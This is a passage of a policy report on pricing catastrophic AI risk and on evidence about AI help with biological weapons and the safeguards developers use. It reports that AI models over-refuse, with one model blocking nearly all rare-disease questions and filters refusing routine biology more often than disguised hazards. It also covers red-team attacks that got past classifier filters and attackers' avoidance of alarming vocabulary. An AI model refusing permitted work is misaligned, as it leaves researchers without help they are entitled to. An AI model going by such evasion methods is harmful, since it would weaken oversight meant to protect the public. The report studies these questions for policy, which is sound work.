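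To illustrate the last step, suppose that the probability of a given number of halvings is inversely proportional to the tenth power of that number. Twenty-one halvings are then about 61% as likely as twenty, but an extra unit of consumption is worth four times as much after twenty-one as after twenty. The twenty-first halving therefore contributes about 2.5 times as much to the total as the twentieth. Later halvings contribute even more, so the sum grows without limit.

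Taken literally, the result means that people should give up almost everything today to guarantee a little consumption in the future. Weitzman did not recommend this. He put a limit on the loss, similar to the value of a statistical life but for civilisation as a whole, and the answer then depends heavily on the size of that limit. He concluded more broadly that analysts have more reason to worry about an extreme disaster when its probability is vague. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to these basic ideas than to the particular mathematics.

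His fellow economist Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that the theorem holds only if consumption can fall all the way towards zero and the resulting harm is unlimited. Twenty halvings would leave people with a millionth of today's consumption, which nobody could survive on. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, points out that a society with such preferences would, unlike any real society, spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision, even one in 10^1,000,000.

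The tail also has to be very fat. In Nordhaus's simplified version, the expected value of an extra unit is infinite only if risk aversion is at least k + 1, where k measures how quickly extreme falls become rare. His estimates of k, based on economic disasters in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, were mostly between 2.3 and 4.5. With a k of 3, the theorem would need a risk aversion of at least 4, which he considers higher than people normally show. These estimates are decent evidence about wars and depressions, but little evidence about a kind of disaster that has never happened.

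The dismal theorem also does not include policies, so it does not refute Parson's point about dangers that no measure can reduce. Nordhaus notes that even if the expected loss from asteroids were infinite, the worst impacts would be irrelevant to policy if nothing could prevent them. He still thought that extreme events deserved close attention, and he included "robotic enslavement" among the other events to which the theorem might apply.

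### Putting prices on imagined disasters

*Dark Speculation* proposes a practical way to estimate the odds of events that have never happened. It builds on an exercise the US government runs for terrorism insurance. In one round, officials asked insurers to imagine a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and a load of radioactive caesium exploding at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The officials specified the wind and the contaminated area, and the insurers had to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

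Carpenter and colleagues would do the same for AI, repeatedly and on a larger scale. One team would write a detailed scenario. In their example, a terrorist uses an AI model to produce a nerve agent and spreads it in twenty New York subway cars, and 5,000 people ride in them before the system shuts down. Insurance underwriters would then estimate how often such an event might occur and how much it would cost. An agency would add the results to its running estimate of total risk, publish them and commission another scenario.

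Suppose underwriters give one scenario a yearly chance of 1 in 2,000 and a cost of $40 billion. That scenario adds $20 million a year to the expected loss. An analyst who counted only past events would have put that figure at zero. Writing out the scenario may also reveal a point where someone could intervene, such as a terrorist's attempt to get into a laboratory.

The proposal separates the writers from the underwriters so that the underwriters can treat a frightening story sceptically. This sensibly guards against panic, since people tend to overestimate the probability of a vivid story. It works only if the underwriters are calmer than the writers. The paper concedes that if both groups are too anxious, their estimates could lead a regulator to ban or delay a technology without good reason.

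The exercise cannot show whether the underwriters' probabilities are right. The Atlanta exercise is only a partial precedent, because insurers were asked for the cost of the bomb and not for its likelihood. Underwriters can work out the cost from property values and wages, but they have no more past cases for estimating the likelihood of an AI-assisted attack than the forecasters in the 2022 tournament had. The paper's mathematics does not solve this problem. It proves that an analyst who skips the exercise will estimate a lower loss than one who does it, but the difference is the first analyst's error, as the paper claims, only if the scenarios and their prices are roughly accurate.

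Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Writers may favour dramatic or familiar disasters, and there will be some dangers that nobody thinks of. The basic model treats catastrophes as independent, but one newly discovered weakness could set off a series of attacks. Publishing the scenarios could also give attackers ideas. The exercise would be most useful for showing which assumptions drive an estimate and which precautions would help in many scenarios at once.

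### When the analysis may be wrong

Some analyses do produce a definite and very small probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why a reader should not take such a figure at face value. An analysis gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

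P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the analysis is flawed and, if it is, a 1-in-1,000 chance of the catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw adds a risk of one in a million. The total risk is therefore about a thousand times the original estimate, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the analysis is wrong.

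A 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model suggesting that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all received the scrutiny that leading journals give. Experts can leave out something important even when the stakes are high. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because their model had ignored a reaction involving one form of lithium.

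The Brookhaven accelerator that Posner discussed is another example. One influential safety analysis used an argument of about 30 steps to put the chance of a disaster at less than two in a billion for each year of operation. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole argument had a 0.3% chance of being wrong, far higher than the estimated risk of disaster. After the accelerator had been running for five years, two researchers noticed a gap in the analysis. It had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Correcting for this lowered the estimated risk to less than one in a trillion a year.

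*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a probability of disaster below one in 10^40 for the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva. No human argument is reliable enough to support a figure that small. Analysts can be more confident of safety if they find several independent arguments, since all of them would have to fail for a disaster to occur.

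The formula's weakness is that someone has to supply the chance of catastrophe if the analysis is wrong. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what that chance is for the collider. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that in AI no model can be used to estimate the probability that it is wrong, so any correction must be a guess. The formula can be used to show that a reassuring estimate is unreliable, but people would still lack a reliable one to replace it.

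The correction also may not be enough to justify expensive AI regulation. Suppose that Tarn, the hypothetical developer, estimates a one-in-a-billion yearly chance that its model will contribute to a million deaths, and the correction raises this to one in a million. The expected toll rises from a thousandth of a death to one death a year, valued at about $13 million. That might justify a second opinion on Tarn's safety tests, but it is nowhere near enough to justify the $500 million rule in the worked example.

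### Vast harms at minute probabilities

If the possibility of error keeps every probability above zero, a large enough harm might seem to justify any precaution. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated the problem in "Pascal's Mugging" (2009). An unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him much more the next day. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying. The mugger then claims to have magical powers and raises his offer to an astronomical number of extra days of happy life. However little Pascal trusts him, a large enough promised reward gives handing over the wallet a higher expected value than keeping it.

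Ignoring minute probabilities is easy, but it requires a threshold, and whether a risk falls below it can depend on the period considered. Bradley Monton defends this approach in "How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility" (2019), arguing that people who always follow expected value can needlessly end up poor or close to death. He would treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested a threshold of 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. A catastrophe with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 is above that threshold, but its daily chance is about 1 in 365,000, so a regulator who applied Buffon's rule one day at a time would never act on it.

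Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in "A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" that every alternative has a drawback. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that has a 99.9% chance of giving ten years. This looks like an excellent trade, and so does the next one, which again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the ticket promises 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, so the person will almost certainly die that night.

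In Beckstead and Thomas's terms, accepting every trade is reckless, and stopping at any point is timid because it means refusing an enormous gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. The only alternative is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, which violates a basic principle of consistent comparison.

Hayden Wilkinson's "In Defence of Fanaticism" (2022) defends the view that a tiny chance of a sufficiently large good is better than a modest good for certain. He argues that people who reject this view face worse problems. For example, their ranking of two options can depend on events in ancient Egypt that neither option could affect. His arguments show that every simple rule for small probabilities has some strange results. But they give a legislator little reason to adopt fanaticism as policy, since anyone could then control what the government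 does by describing a sufficiently terrible catastrophe.

Many such stories also have equally plausible opposites. Critics told Ord and colleagues that their reasoning would forbid someone to drop a pencil, because nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues replied that nobody can prove that holding the pencil won't destroy it either, and with no plausible mechanism on either side, the two possibilities cancel out. AI-assisted pandemics are different because people can describe how one might happen.

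### Are the estimates for AI that small?

Published estimates of catastrophe from AI are much too high for Pascal's mugging to be a fair comparison. *Big Bang, Low Bar* calls them "very far from tiny". Even *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay by Bates that presents its low figure as a radical claim, puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% by 2100 is about 1 in 20,000 a year if spread evenly. By comparison, Ord and colleagues put the yearly chance of a large asteroid impact at about one in a billion, and governments spend substantial sums studying that risk.

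All these forecasts could be far too high, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect. But Pascal's mugger can overcome any doubt only because he can always promise more, and the stakes here are limited if we count only people alive today. At $13 million each, eight billion lives are worth about $100 quadrillion. If the $500 million rule removed a fifth of the risk of losing them all, it would break even when the yearly chance of that loss was about 1 in 42 million, and it would fail the test at any lower chance. Adding vast numbers of future people would remove this limit, which is another reason for governments to leave them out of the calculation.

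The minute probability may instead be the chance that the rule prevents the catastrophe. Estimates of extinction from AI mostly concern systems that escape human control, and a biology filter or an insurance policy might do very little about those. At the superforecasters' median, the $500 million rule would break even if it removed one ten-thousandth of the risk. Its supporters would then be relying on about one chance in 200 million each year that the rule prevents extinction, and no experiment could detect an effect that small. A case based on AI-assisted pandemics or cyberattacks is easier to check, because researchers can test whether a model helps people carry out such attacks and whether a safeguard stops the model from helping.

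## What is known about AI and biological weapons

To start an epidemic deliberately, an attacker has to obtain materials, make a pathogen in a laboratory and release it before anyone intervenes. A model could help with any of these steps, but most research concerns the laboratory work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report released with a new model, lists learning laboratory skills as one of the main obstacles for novices. The evidence so far on whether AI helps is mixed. Frontier models beat most virologists on written tests, but in the largest laboratory trial to date, beginners who used AI were no more likely to finish the work than those who had only the internet.

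### Written tests

The best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test (2025), which the nonprofit SecureBio helped to develop. Each question describes a problem with an experiment, sometimes with an image, and offers four to ten statements about it. An answer earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Thirty-six expert virologists, who could look things up, averaged 22.1%. In 2025 the leading model outperformed 94% of the experts, including on questions in their own specialities, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026).

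Models have since extended their lead. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8% in OpenAI's own testing and 57.8% in SecureBio's, which excluded questions the model refused to answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, also from September, reports a score of 58%, compared with 59% for the previous version. SecureBio also gave Astra a separate test on pathogens that could serve as weapons, on which it did about as well as an earlier OpenAI model. These scores may therefore be a poor guide to whether each new model is more dangerous than the last.

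The questions also leave out openly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, another developer's account of its new model, treats the virology test as a measure of relevant knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability" (*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026)). That description is fair, because the test does not show whether an untrained person could act on a model's explanation of why an experiment failed, although an attacker would want an assistant that could give one.

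### Beginners with and without AI

Uplift studies compare people who have an AI model with people who don't. *Bioweapons*, a secondary summary of the research, reports that in 2024 RAND found no statistically significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with AI and those written with the internet alone. The models in that study are long obsolete.

Two larger studies appeared in February 2026, and they seem to contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 beginners difficult biology problems to solve in writing or on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background alternated between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific training and could program, typically did one long task, either with AI or with only the internet. Participants were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it (95% confidence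 interval 2.63 to 6.87). Beginners with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests that experts had also answered.

The other study took place in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had very little laboratory experience. Seventy-seven had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off, while 76 had the internet with AI blocked. Participants worked alone with a harmless virus on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

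Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect of AI. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

Other results from the trial favour AI. In the human cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range runs from 0.74 to 2.62. They turned to this analysis because few people had finished,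 which makes it less trustworthy than one planned in advance. The result still makes a modest benefit more likely than none.

### Why the results differ

A likely reason for the gap between the fourfold and 1.4-fold benefits is that laboratory work requires tacit skill, which people learn by watching and practising. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Video can show what healthy cells look like or how to handle them without contamination, which written answers convey poorly. The age of the models cannot explain the gap, because both studies used models from about the same period.

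Beginners also struggle to judge a model's advice. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong answers, and participants lacked the knowledge to spot them. The AI group requested materials sooner than the others but did not request the right ones more often. Experts write the questions in virology tests in precise technical language and include all the relevant facts, but a beginner at a laboratory bench may not know which facts are relevant.

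Participants in both studies may have benefited less because they used the models poorly. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored the beginners using them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. More skilful users might have gained more, although the participants who used AI most were no better at growing cells than the rest.

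The trial also gives some reason to doubt that tacit skill is always a serious barrier. More than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells, which was supposed to be hard to learn without a teacher. Nearly everyone failed at assembling DNA and at producing the virus. Models may improve faster at DNA assembly, since much of it consists of choosing the right sequences.

It is uncertain how well the trial describes today's models. It ended in August 2025, about a year before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating it as an estimate of the worst case. Nobody has published a repeat on the same scale with the models of late 2026. Written tests show that models know more than they did, but the trial gives reason not to infer laboratory success from written scores.

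### How developers rate their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic each use two main levels of biological and chemical risk. OpenAI rates a model High if the model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, and Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or could do all the engineering without human help. Anthropic's lower level, CB-1, covers models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Its higher level, CB-2, covers models that could stand in for the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

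The companies began to apply the lower levels in 2025. That June, OpenAI executives said they expected upcoming models to reach High (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI then gave that rating to ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice. Anthropic had already adopted stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4, partly because its trials found that the model helped novices plan how to acquire biological weapons. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants. With groups that small, one unusually able person can change the result.

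OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra High but not Critical. Astra passed the company's marks on three of the four tests for the High level, though OpenAI thinks two of those tests may have become too easy to be useful. On one of them, the score depends heavily on how refusals are counted. Astra answered 63% of the 60 questions correctly, compared with 80% for experts, but counting every refusal as correct raises its score to 90%. OpenAI relies on the higher figure so as not to mistake reluctance for ignorance. That is sensible, but it makes the figure an upper limit on what Astra knows. On the fourth test, which asks how to correct errors in published laboratory procedures, Astra fell short of the experts' mark even with refusals counted as correct.

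Anthropic relies more on human judgement. It asked specialists to develop attack scenarios with Claude Mythos 5.1 and rate the model's help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it was about as helpful as a knowledgeable specialist, but a third rated it 0. Reviewers found large numerical errors and guesses presented as facts. Users who knew enough to challenge the model tended to catch its mistakes, while others carried them forward, much as in the laboratory trial.

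In another exercise, Anthropic paired each of five biologists with an AI specialist, and the teams spent 16 hours devising a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Teams with a plant-disease specialist did slightly better, but the graders could not reliably tell their work from that of the generalists. Seven of the nine participants who gave a view thought the task would have been impossible without the model. These results suggest that AI can narrow the gap between a trained biologist and a specialist. But the exercise had no comparison group without AI, and five teams are too few to show how large the effect is.

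Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as CB-1 and concludes that it falls short of CB-2. In the summary of its report, Anthropic judges that the model has CB-1 abilities, but in the detailed results it writes only that they "may cross" the threshold and that it is difficult to be fully confident. OpenAI similarly calls its High rating precautionary and accepts that further laboratory studies might change it. These ratings give a company good reason to add safeguards, but they are weak evidence that a novice with the model could make a weapon.

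Neither company's biology results include an evaluation by a government body. SecureBio's tests of Astra provide some outside scrutiny, but most of the public evidence on these two models comes from the companies that want to sell them. Both companies chose the more cautious classification, even though their interest in sales might have led them to play down the danger.

### Materials, skill and intent

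Sceptics doubt that a model's advice would make much difference to a real attacker. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, notes that bioterrorist attacks have been very rare and that some experts consider AI-assisted ones speculative. Very few people want to cause an epidemic, and a model that explains virology does not give anyone a motive. An attacker would also need a laboratory and supplies as well as instructions. Active Site gave its 153 participants a laboratory and supplies, but only nine completed the core tasks, which were simpler than the work a real attacker would have to do.

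The usual reply is that an attack requires all of these things at once, so making one of them more common raises the overall risk even if the others stay rare. Righetti applies this principle in a model of attacks by individuals or very small groups. He estimates how many people could make a virus without being stopped, then multiplies that number by the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attempt would start an epidemic, and the number of people the epidemic would kill.

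Righetti then supposes that AI lets an extra 10% of science graduates make an influenza virus and also helps with planning an attack. The number of capable people rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%, because most of the newly capable people are not trained biologists and he assumes they are less likely to try. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. A panel of six experts and five superforecasters gave a similar starting figure but estimated a smaller increase, to 8,000.

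These figures already account for the sceptics' point about intent. In the scenario with AI, Righetti assumes that about six science graduates in every hundred million would try in a given year. His logic is persuasive, since a tenfold increase in the number of capable people would matter even if the motive were that rare. His reply is less persuasive about current models, because nobody has shown that they provide the skill he supposes. The Active Site trial found no increase in completion of the core tasks, though its results narrowly fail to exclude a gain of ten percentage points, and the participants were not making influenza.

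The argument may be stronger for people who already have training, because they can recognise bad advice and have more of the skills that a text-based assistant cannot teach. Righetti assumes that AI would double the share of biologists with laboratory PhDs who could make a virus, from 20% to 40%. Active Site's trial excluded such people, so it provides no evidence about how much AI would help them. Even they could still struggle to get materials. In an Anthropic test, Mythos 5.1 could not reliably get around the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, although the company has doubts about the test.

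### The chance of an epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants expected AI to match such a team after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

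After o3 had reached that level, the institute surveyed 77 forecasters, whose median estimate of the risk was again 0.3%, not 1.5% (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). These forecasters were a different group from those in the first survey, and their question also covered outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Even so, o3's test result seems to have affected forecasts much less than the first survey implied.

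The laboratory trial, by contrast, slightly lowered estimates of the outbreak risk. Before seeing its results, the median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure. Virologists' forecasts were further off than superforecasters'. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

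The individual estimates behind these medians vary widely. In the first round of the later survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. The table gives the expected loss for each estimate, assuming that the epidemic kills exactly 100,000 people and that each death is valued at $13 million, as in the earlier worked example. The last column gives the share of the risk that the $500 million rule in that example would have to remove to cover its cost.

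| Estimate | Yearly chance | Expected deaths a year | Expected loss a year | Share the rule must remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile, later survey | 0.005% | 5 | $65 million | More than all of it |
| Median after the trial results | 0.2% | 200 | $2.6 billion | 19% |
| Median expert, 2025 survey | 0.3% | 300 | $3.9 billion | 13% |
| Upper quartile, later survey | 1% | 1,000 | $13 billion | 4% |
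| Median expert if AI matches top virologists | 1.5% | 1,500 | $19.5 billion | 3% |

The highest estimate justifies the rule if it removes even a small part of the risk, but the lowest does not justify it. The assumed death toll matters about as much as the choice of estimate. Righetti's central figure for an epidemic is 2.5 million deaths, and at that toll the rule would be justified even under the lowest estimate if it removed about a third of the risk. But the forecasts include laboratory accidents and attacks carried out without AI, which a rule for AI developers would not prevent.

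A repeat of the trial with newer models could narrow the disagreement. If 25% of people with AI completed the core tasks and 5% of the others did, the median forecast of an outbreak would rise to 0.7%. After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial. These forecasters had overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory, but participants in the 2025 survey had underestimated how quickly AI would improve on the virology test, so the new predictions could be too high or too low.

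Experts in the 2025 survey also estimated how much safeguards would help. If AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus, their median estimate of the yearly risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if developers also kept model weights private and protected the models against attempts to bypass their restrictions, and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. On the same assumptions as in the table, that reduction is worth 850 lives, or about $11 billion, a year. But the experts were considering AI far more helpful than the laboratory trial found, and part of the benefit would come from screening by DNA suppliers.

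## What a biosecurity requirement could demand

The experts who made that last estimate judged several safeguards together, but lawmakers have to choose among them. The safeguards differ in how much they cost, who pays and how easily an inspector can check them. Some take effect before the model exists, and others only once people are using it.

### Removing hazardous material from the training data

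A model learns biology from its training text, so its developer can try to leave the dangerous parts out. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text. A simple program first searched each document for words common in hazardous biology papers. If it found at least two, a classifier (a small model that sorts text into categories) decided whether to keep the document. Over 90% of documents did not need this second check.

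The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge and much worse on questions about hazardous biology. Running the classifier took 0.83% of the computing power used for training. That share should be even lower for a frontier model, because the computing power needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, not the model's size.

The main doubt is whether the result holds for frontier models. By a standard rule of thumb, each of these models took about 2 × 10^22 operations to train, over 4,000 times less than the American threshold. A much more capable model might work out facts it never read. Even the small filtered models could use hazardous information when the prompt included it. However, a person who already has the right document needs the model less.

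Filtering also removes knowledge that legitimate biologists could use. The strictest version discarded every document that the word list caught, about 8% of all documents. The classifier judged nearly half of the documents caught in the last phase of training to be harmless. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could give trusted users a separate database of the missing material.

An inspector could check compliance by running the filter on a sample of the training data and then testing the finished model. By August 2025, several developers had mentioned filtering their data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained precisely what they removed or how they measured the effect. Requiring developers to disclose this, at least to a regulator, would add little burden. A filtering requirement makes sense only for future models, since developers would have to retrain existing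 ones to comply.

### Testing for dangerous ability

Test results can determine which other duties apply, though testing does not itself make a model safer. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposes that the law require developers to test their models for biological-weapons ability and publish a summary of the results. Developers would also have to have an independent evaluator read their unredacted risk reports and publish a review. Anthropic worries that companies would look for lenient evaluators and suggests that a government agency could rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random.

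Computer-based tests take little time. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on three biology tasks, and the human experts whose scores serve as a comparison spent a total of 175 hours on it. Laboratory trials are more informative but much slower. By the time the Active Site trial's results appeared, developers had released newer models. A law could reasonably require computer-based tests before every major release and a laboratory trial every year or two.

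Evaluators need a version of the model without its safeguards, because a model may refuse a task it is able to do. Several models refused every attempt at one ABC-Bench task, so their results on it don't show whether they could have done it. Anyone who holds such a version becomes a target for thieves, so Anthropic would require evaluators to secure it against theft.

### Training the model to refuse

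Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, usually by rewarding refusals. This adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, but the results are uneven. On an ABC-Bench task whose harmful purpose the testers had disguised, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every time. On a task about designing DNA fragments, the two Claude models refused more than half the time. On a task about programming a laboratory robot, only GPT-5.4 ever refused. Some of these refusals may have come from separate filters rather than training.

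*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) measured the filter's blocks and the model's refusals separately. When GPT-5.5 was given legitimate biology tasks, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of attempts and the model declined another 4%. An inspector can check trained refusals with a standard set of requests, but a model may refuse one wording and answer another. Attackers have repeatedly got past trained refusals, which is why developers add filters.

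### Screening questions and answers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's filter. The company writes a "constitution", a set of rules about which content is acceptable, and uses a model to generate many examples from it. It then trains two classifiers on the examples. One screens each question, while the other screens the answer as the model writes it and can stop the model partway through. When threats change, the company can rewrite the rules and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

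That version added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic. They built a series of successors and had people try to defeat each one. The attackers sought answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a high-risk failure of the safeguard when an attack got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

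| Design | Relative computing cost | High-risk failures | Attack queries | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter first, stronger one if needed | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe of the model's internal activity first, stronger filter if needed | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

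The last design uses less than a fortieth of the computation that the second does, because its probe reuses calculations the model already makes and passes only about 5.5% of exchanges to the stronger filter.

The evidence that the later designs are harder to defeat is weaker. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the last design and found one high-risk failure, after 30 hours of work. No attack got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. But if the last design were as easy to defeat as the first one in the table, a result at least this good would still occur about 15% of the time. Experts working outside the bounty programme also found attacks that defeated the third design across the board, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. A good filter probably stops most novices, but a law should not assume that it will stop a skilled and patient attacker.

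A filter that refuses only 0.05% of all exchanges, or one in 2,000, could still refuse 5% of biology questions. This would happen if 1% of exchanges concerned biology and all the refusals fell among them.

The number of wrongful refusals also depends on how cautious the developer chooses to be. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology blocked. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) found that the model refused 17.4% of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and 99.4% of questions about diagnosing rare diseases. GPT-5 and two older Claude models refused almost none. All three correctly answered 215 of the 258 licensing questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong.

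Anthropic's system is supposed to pass blocked questions to an older model. Okonkwo and colleagues, who used Anthropic's API, found no sign of this in any of their 1,945 refusals, so for users like them a block meant no answer.

In August Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules and reduced biology blocks by about 85% in its own testing, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the blocking had become "a running joke" and that some users' sessions had stopped mid-task. Fable 5 still blocks virology, toxicology and the design of new molecules.

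Tests by Wintermute and colleagues suggest that filters react too much to vocabulary. The tests used 61 routine tasks from published research and 46 fictional ones that concealed a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. One routine task involved designing molecules that bind to cobra venom, as a researcher might do to develop an antivenom.

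These figures overstate the problem in ordinary use. The routine tasks often contained alarming words, while the writers of the hazardous tasks avoided them. The benchmark also has no openly dangerous requests, which filters should catch more easily. Still, an attacker with some training would also avoid alarming words. The models sometimes recognised a hidden hazard when they could examine the data, but the filters blocked so many requests that there is little evidence on how often this would help.

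### A vaccine researcher's question

Suppose Ines, a virologist at a small university, is developing a live influenza vaccine. Live vaccines contain a weakened virus, so she has to grow the virus to make one. She asks the model built by Tarn, the hypothetical developer, why her virus is growing poorly. An attacker might ask nearly the same question, and Tarn's filter blocks hers.

Suppose Tarn receives a million questions a year about growing viruses, and ten come from would-be attackers. The filter stops 97% of the dangerous questions and blocks 10% of the others. Each year it stops about ten dangerous questions and refuses about 100,000 legitimate ones, or roughly 10,000 for every dangerous one.

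If each wrongful refusal wastes half an hour of a researcher's time, worth $30, the total cost is $3 million a year. At $13 million per life, the filter would be worth that cost if it prevented one expected death every four years. Delays to the research could matter far more. If Ines's vaccine would save 1,000 lives a year, finishing it one day late would mean nearly three more deaths, a loss of about $36 million. A biosecurity rule therefore needs some way for people like Ines to get past the filter.

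### Verified access for biologists

Under verified access, a developer checks who a biologist is and then relaxes the filter for that person. Anthropic sells the same model as Claude Fable 5.1, which has tighter safeguards, and as Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser ones and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the company set up its programme for life scientists with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September 2026.

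OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* would require an applicant such as Ines's university to prove its identity and show that her research fits its mission. The university would also have to confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insider threats and a named person who oversees the access. It would have to report suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours and cover OpenAI's costs if someone sued over use that broke the terms.

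A large drug company can do all this easily, but a small laboratory may not have the staff, and a university's lawyers may object to the promise to cover OpenAI's costs. Access also depends on location. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, only a set of US organisations could use it. OpenAI's plan to give academic laboratories its specialised biology model covers those at American universities, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. If Ines works in Brazil, she may have to wait while her American competitors use the better model. In the meantime, biologists without special access can use Anthropic's less capable Opus models, as Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* explains.

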